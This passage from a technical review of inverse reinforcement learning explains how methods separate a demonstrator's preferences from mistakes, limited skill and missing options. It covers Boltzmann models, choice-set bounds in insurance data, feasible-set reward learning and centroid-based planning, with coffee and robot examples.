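If she takes a detour, the learner can attribute it to a preference for the longer road or to poor control of the robot. Repeated trips help distinguish these explanations, since a preference tends to produce the same detour every time, while poor control produces different ones.

In the main test, simulated people steered a robot across maps with preferred roads, slow zones and areas to avoid. The test compared the joint learner with one learner that assumed a wrong reward and another that assumed a wrong skill level. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues report that the joint learner's errors were on average two orders of magnitude smaller. The comparison favors the joint learner, because its list of candidates always included the true reward and skill, while the wrong skill level always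 came from a different group (an expert treated as a beginner, for example). When the list left out the truth, the joint learner did worse, and its performance declined further as the distance between the truth and the candidates grew.

Even when its list of candidates included the truth, the joint learner couldn't distinguish its two lowest skill levels, betas of 0.1 and 0.2, after 20 demonstrations, though 40 helped. On a pair with a margin of 1, raters at these levels pick the better option 52.5% and 55% of the time. Separating those rates by two standard errors takes about 1,600 choices, compared with about 30 for betas of 1 and 2.

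Estimating a person's skill, beta, also fails to correct for options she lacked. The person in the coffee example could keep at most 25% of the coffee, but the learner assumes she could have kept 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the reward is "keep", every positive beta predicts that she keeps more than half on average, so the learner's best fit is to treat her as choosing at random. If the reward is "spill", a beta of about 2.3 fits her demonstrations better than chance. Comparing the best fit for each reward, ten demonstrations favour "spill" by 14 to 1. With beta fixed at 5, each demonstration multiplied the odds by 12, so evidence for the wrong reward still accumulates when the learner estimates beta, but much more slowly.

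### Separating a language model's preferences from its mistakes

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes decision errors in more detail. The researchers had three language models of about 30 billion parameters play games against a scripted partner. In each round, the model picked a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. Its choices affected its own money, the partner's money and an environmental outcome.

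The preference part of their model gives a weight to each of these outcomes and to inequality between the players. The decision part has five numbers: beta, a discount on future rounds, a tendency to repeat the last action, the share ω of decisions that look only one round ahead, and the share ℓ that are random lapses. The probability of action a is

$$P(a) = (1-\ell)\big[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a) + \omega\, p_{\text{one}}(a)\big] + \frac{\ell}{11},$$

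where p_full and p_one are Boltzmann probabilities for a player who plans over all the remaining rounds and for one who considers only the current round.

The researchers also gave the language models written personas, such as one that cares only about the environment, so they knew which preferences each model was supposed to have. Estimating the preferences and the decision part together predicted choices in new scenarios better than fixing the preferences at their intended values and estimating only the decision part. It also did better on most measures than estimating preferences while assuming the model plans perfectly.

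Good predictions don't show that the model has correctly separated preferences from mistakes. The persona that was told to care only about the environment should have an environmental weight of 1. The estimated weight averaged 0.985 in a game about preventing a shared loss and 0.423 in a game about a shared resource. The language models may have given the environment less weight in the second game, or they may have misjudged how their actions would affect the resource, a mistake that the decision part of the fitted model doesn't include. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and mistakes together doesn't establish a unique separation between them. They also found that a model fitted in one game often predicted choices in another, but they transferred both parts together, so this doesn't show that the preferences alone carry over.

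Observing choices in varied situations can rule out some explanations for them. For instance, a selfish choice in the last round can't be due to short-sightedness, because no rounds follow. Without a persona, the language models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own in standard economic choice tasks, but almost none in the games. They also earned more for themselves in the last round than their answers to those tasks predicted, so short-sightedness can't explain the whole difference.

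### What choices alone cannot tell apart

Beta and the reward enter the Boltzmann formula only as a product, so Abels and colleagues have to fix the scale of the reward, which they do by making the sizes of the preference weights add up to 1. The formula also gives the same choice probabilities for a person who reliably pursues a reward and one who reliably picks the worst option under the opposite reward. Both papers exclude the second case by assuming that beta isn't negative, which is sensible for people but isn't inferred from their choices.

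Preferring the simplest explanation probably won't settle such questions. If a learner infers the reward and the model of behaviour from the same data and looks for the simplest combination of the two, some degenerate solutions will always be available to it. Skalse and Abate (2024) summarise this 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

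Unknown options add another ambiguity. Suppose the person with the coffee always keeps 25% of it. She may want to keep the coffee but have been able to keep only 0% or 25%, or she may want to spill it but have been able to keep only 25% or 50%. Her demonstration is equally probable under both explanations at any beta. We could distinguish the explanations by her mistakes, since she would sometimes keep 0% in the first case and 50% in the second, but a reliable demonstrator rarely makes such mistakes.

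Even when a learner knows the options and the decision process, several rewards may fit the choices it observes. Skalse and Abate call this partial identifiability. If a commuter always takes her best route and always chooses the bridge, her choices don't show whether she prefers the tunnel or the ferry, though this matters only if the bridge closes. This ambiguity doesn't come from hidden outcomes like those Lang and colleagues studied, since she and the learner can both see everything. Observing her choices in other settings, such as on days when the bridge is closed, can reduce it.

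### Assuming only a minimum number of options

Economists have a method that accepts this ambiguity and works out what the choices still rule out. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* assumes that everyone had at least κ (kappa) of the feasible options, without assuming which ones. If there are N feasible options, a person can lack at most N − κ of them. In the worst case she lacks the N − κ best and takes the next one, so her choice must be among the

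$$N - \kappa + 1$$

best options by her own preferences. With five options and κ = 2, her choice is one of the best four, which means only that it isn't the worst. With κ = 1 it could be any of them, and the choice reveals nothing.

One such choice says little, but the method combines many. For any group K of options, preferences can fit the data only if

$$P(\text{choice is in } K) \;\le\; P(K \text{ contains one of the person's } N-\kappa+1 \text{ best}).$$

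The paper proves that exactly the preferences that could have produced the data satisfy a finite list of these inequalities. The options can depend on a person's tastes in any way, so the method still works when cat people and dog people see different options.

The researchers applied it to 111,890 American households that bought collision insurance for their cars. Each household chose one of five deductibles, the amount the household itself pays after an accident: $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. The researchers set κ to 3, so the deductible a household chose had to be among its three best.

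About 15% of households chose the $200 deductible, which is hard to explain if they could choose any of the five deductibles. Moving from $100 to $200 lowered the premium by the same amount as moving from $200 to $250, but added twice as much to the cost of an accident. A household that finds the first move worthwhile should therefore also make the second. This always holds for households that care only about average cost, and the researchers found that it also holds for practically every household at reasonable levels of risk aversion. Households that chose $200 may not have considered the better alternative, or the sales agent may not have offered it.

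Comparing the predicted and actual shares puts an upper limit on how many households chose from the full list. Suppose the $100 deductible would be best for 40% of a group, but only 8% choose it. If the number of options a household has doesn't depend on its attitude to risk, at most a fifth of the group can have had all five options. Using similar calculations, the researchers conclude that the choices of at least 76% of households can't be explained without a limited choice set.

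The figure is a limit for the whole population, so it doesn't identify the households concerned. It also depends on the assumption that a household always picks the best deductible available to it, as judged by a standard economic model of risk. A household that saw all five deductibles and chose $200 because it seemed a sensible middle would count as lacking options.

The method gives a range for people's preferences instead of a single estimate. A household with average risk aversion would pay between $62 and $307 above the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Two other models, which specify how choice sets arise, gave ranges of $115–117 and $211–216. These ranges are narrow but don't overlap, so most of their precision came from the assumptions about choice sets. Data from more households would make the limits of the wide range more accurate but wouldn't reduce it to a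 single value.

Random error in the choices widens the range further. When the researchers added noise equal to half the average price difference between neighbouring deductibles, the data no longer ruled out that every household was indifferent to risk.

Rewards are harder to infer from robot demonstrations and edited text because so many options are feasible. If someone could have edited a draft in a million ways and considered at least ten of them, we can infer from her choice only that her edit isn't among the nine worst of the million.

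### Declaring how far each person falls short

A developer may find it easier to say how good a demonstration is than to count the demonstrator's options. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for an upper bound b_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible behaviour. They then keep every reward r that is consistent with all the bounds:

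$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; b_k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Here d_k lists how often demonstrator k takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. The maximum is over everything possible in the environment. The bound holds for any reason a person falls short, including clumsy controls, ignorance and missing options.

A second poor demonstration can rule out a reward that the first left possible. Suppose the first person keeps 25% of the coffee and the developer declares that she falls at most 80% of a cup short. She falls 75% short under "keep" and 25% short under "spill", so both rewards remain possible. A second person has better controls and keeps 60%, and the developer sets his bound at 50%. He falls 40% short under "keep", which the bound allows, but 60% short under "spill", which it rules out. The learner can now aim to keep the whole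 cup, although neither person did.

Kim and colleagues measure success by the gap, the most that the truly best behaviour d* can fall short under any reward still in the set. They prove that

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\,b)} \big\{\, \lVert d - d^* \rVert_1 + b \,\big\},$$

where the minimum runs over the demonstrators and all mixtures of them. One nearly perfect demonstrator with a small declared bound therefore guarantees a small gap, however many poor ones the data contain.

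A second theorem holds even if no demonstrator is close to perfect. It requires that every badly wrong reward be ruled out by at least one demonstrator's bound. That bound must also be almost exact under a correct reward, so the theorem doesn't apply if the bound is set loosely to be safe.

Methods that seek the most probable reward can fail on the same data. They tend to give a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, so several poor demonstrators can outweigh a good one. Kim and colleagues construct datasets on which their own error bound is arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method (a relative of the Boltzmann formula) and a ranking-based method both have errors above a fixed size. These constructions prove that such failures are possible but don't show that they are common.

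The gridworld experiment had 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was perfect. In the other, each knew a single different portal. The table shows how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
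| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

This measure differs from the usual definition of regret. A reward that gives every action the same score would get a perfect 0, because it makes every behaviour equally good, but it would be useless for training a policy. The results show that the learned reward is consistent with the best behaviour, but they don't show that a policy trained on it would find that behaviour.

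The language-model experiment avoids this weakness. Five simulated demonstrators solved arithmetic problems by calling tools, but each could use only one of the five tools correctly. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to score responses, and the test measured how often it scored a correct response above a nearly correct one. Random guessing would be right half the time. The feasible-set method averaged 70.2%, rising from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing, because most of the tool calls it learned from were wrong.

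Part of the advantage may instead come from extra information that maximum-entropy fitting doesn't normally use. Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the set that most clearly separates the demonstrators from a baseline policy known to be worse, such as the language model before fine-tuning.

### Choosing an action from a set of rewards

Picking one reward and acting on it works well if that reward happens to be the right one. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call this a best-case method. They consider it too optimistic for new situations, where rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well may lead to different actions. They compare it with two rules that use the whole set of these rewards.

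The worst-case rule chooses the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret here is relative to the best policy under each reward in turn. The average-case rule minimises the average regret, which turns out to be simple to do. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so

$$\text{average regret of } \pi = \text{constant} - V^{\pi}(\bar r),$$

where V^π(r̄) is what policy π earns under the average of all the rewards in the set. A robot can therefore follow the rule by planning for this one central reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. The worst-case rule is generally much harder to compute.

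Neither rule makes up for missing information. If "keep" and "spill" both remain possible rewards, a robot that keeps a share x of the coffee has a regret of 1 − x under "keep" and x under "spill". Under the worst-case rule, the robot keeps exactly half, which nobody wants. Under the average-case rule, every share is equally good because the two rewards cancel out.

Both rules also need a limit on the size of the rewards, because if a reward makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal, so does ten times that reward. Without a limit, every policy that is wrong under some reward in the set has infinite worst-case regret, and the average may not exist. The limit also affects the result. If "spill" may be ten times as strong as "keep", the worst-case rule keeps only 9% of the coffee and the average-case rule empties the cup.

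A common choice is to give equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this favours behaviours that are optimal under a larger share of these functions. They reshape the set so that every deterministic policy is equally likely before any demonstration. This removes that bias, but it assumes pointless behaviour is as likely as sensible behaviour, which a developer who knows something about people's aims may not want.

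Declared bounds raise the opposite problem. Shrinking a reward towards zero also shrinks every shortfall, so any demonstration would satisfy any bound. Kim and colleagues prevent this by requiring rewards to be non-negative and add up to one. A flat reward still satisfies every bound, so they need the baseline policy to choose among the rewards that remain.

### When the declared limit is wrong

A limit that is too generous wastes information but leaves the true reward in the set. A limit that is too strict can remove the true reward and keep a wrong one. In the coffee example, with five feasible options, the person really had two of them and fell 75% of a cup short:

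| Rewards that remain | Assumed minimum number of options | Declared bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep" and "spill" | 1 or 2 | 75% of a cup or more |
| Only "spill" | 3 or 4 | From 25% to just under 75% |
| Neither | 5 | Under 25% |

The middle row is the dangerous case because the only reward that still fits all the demonstrations so far is the wrong one. More demonstrations can't fix this, since they can only rule out rewards and never bring one back. A Boltzmann learner with a wrong beta at least keeps some probability on the true reward.

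Kim and colleagues guarantee recovery only if the declared bounds don't exclude any correct reward, and they call choosing the bounds an open problem. They suggest starting with a mild bound and tightening it while monitoring performance on held-out data and checking whether the constraints conflict. But conflict may appear too late, as in the table, where tightening the bound removes "keep" just below 75% but the constraints don't conflict until the bound falls below 25%.

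The insurance study has a similar weakness because its researchers chose the largest κ that the data allowed. A value can be consistent with the data and still be too high. In the coffee example, the largest consistent value is 4, which leaves only "spill".

A developer could get a safer bound from a test separate from the demonstrations. The same person would use the same controls on a task whose reward is known. The developer would measure how far she falls short of the best possible result, then add a margin for the difference between the tasks.
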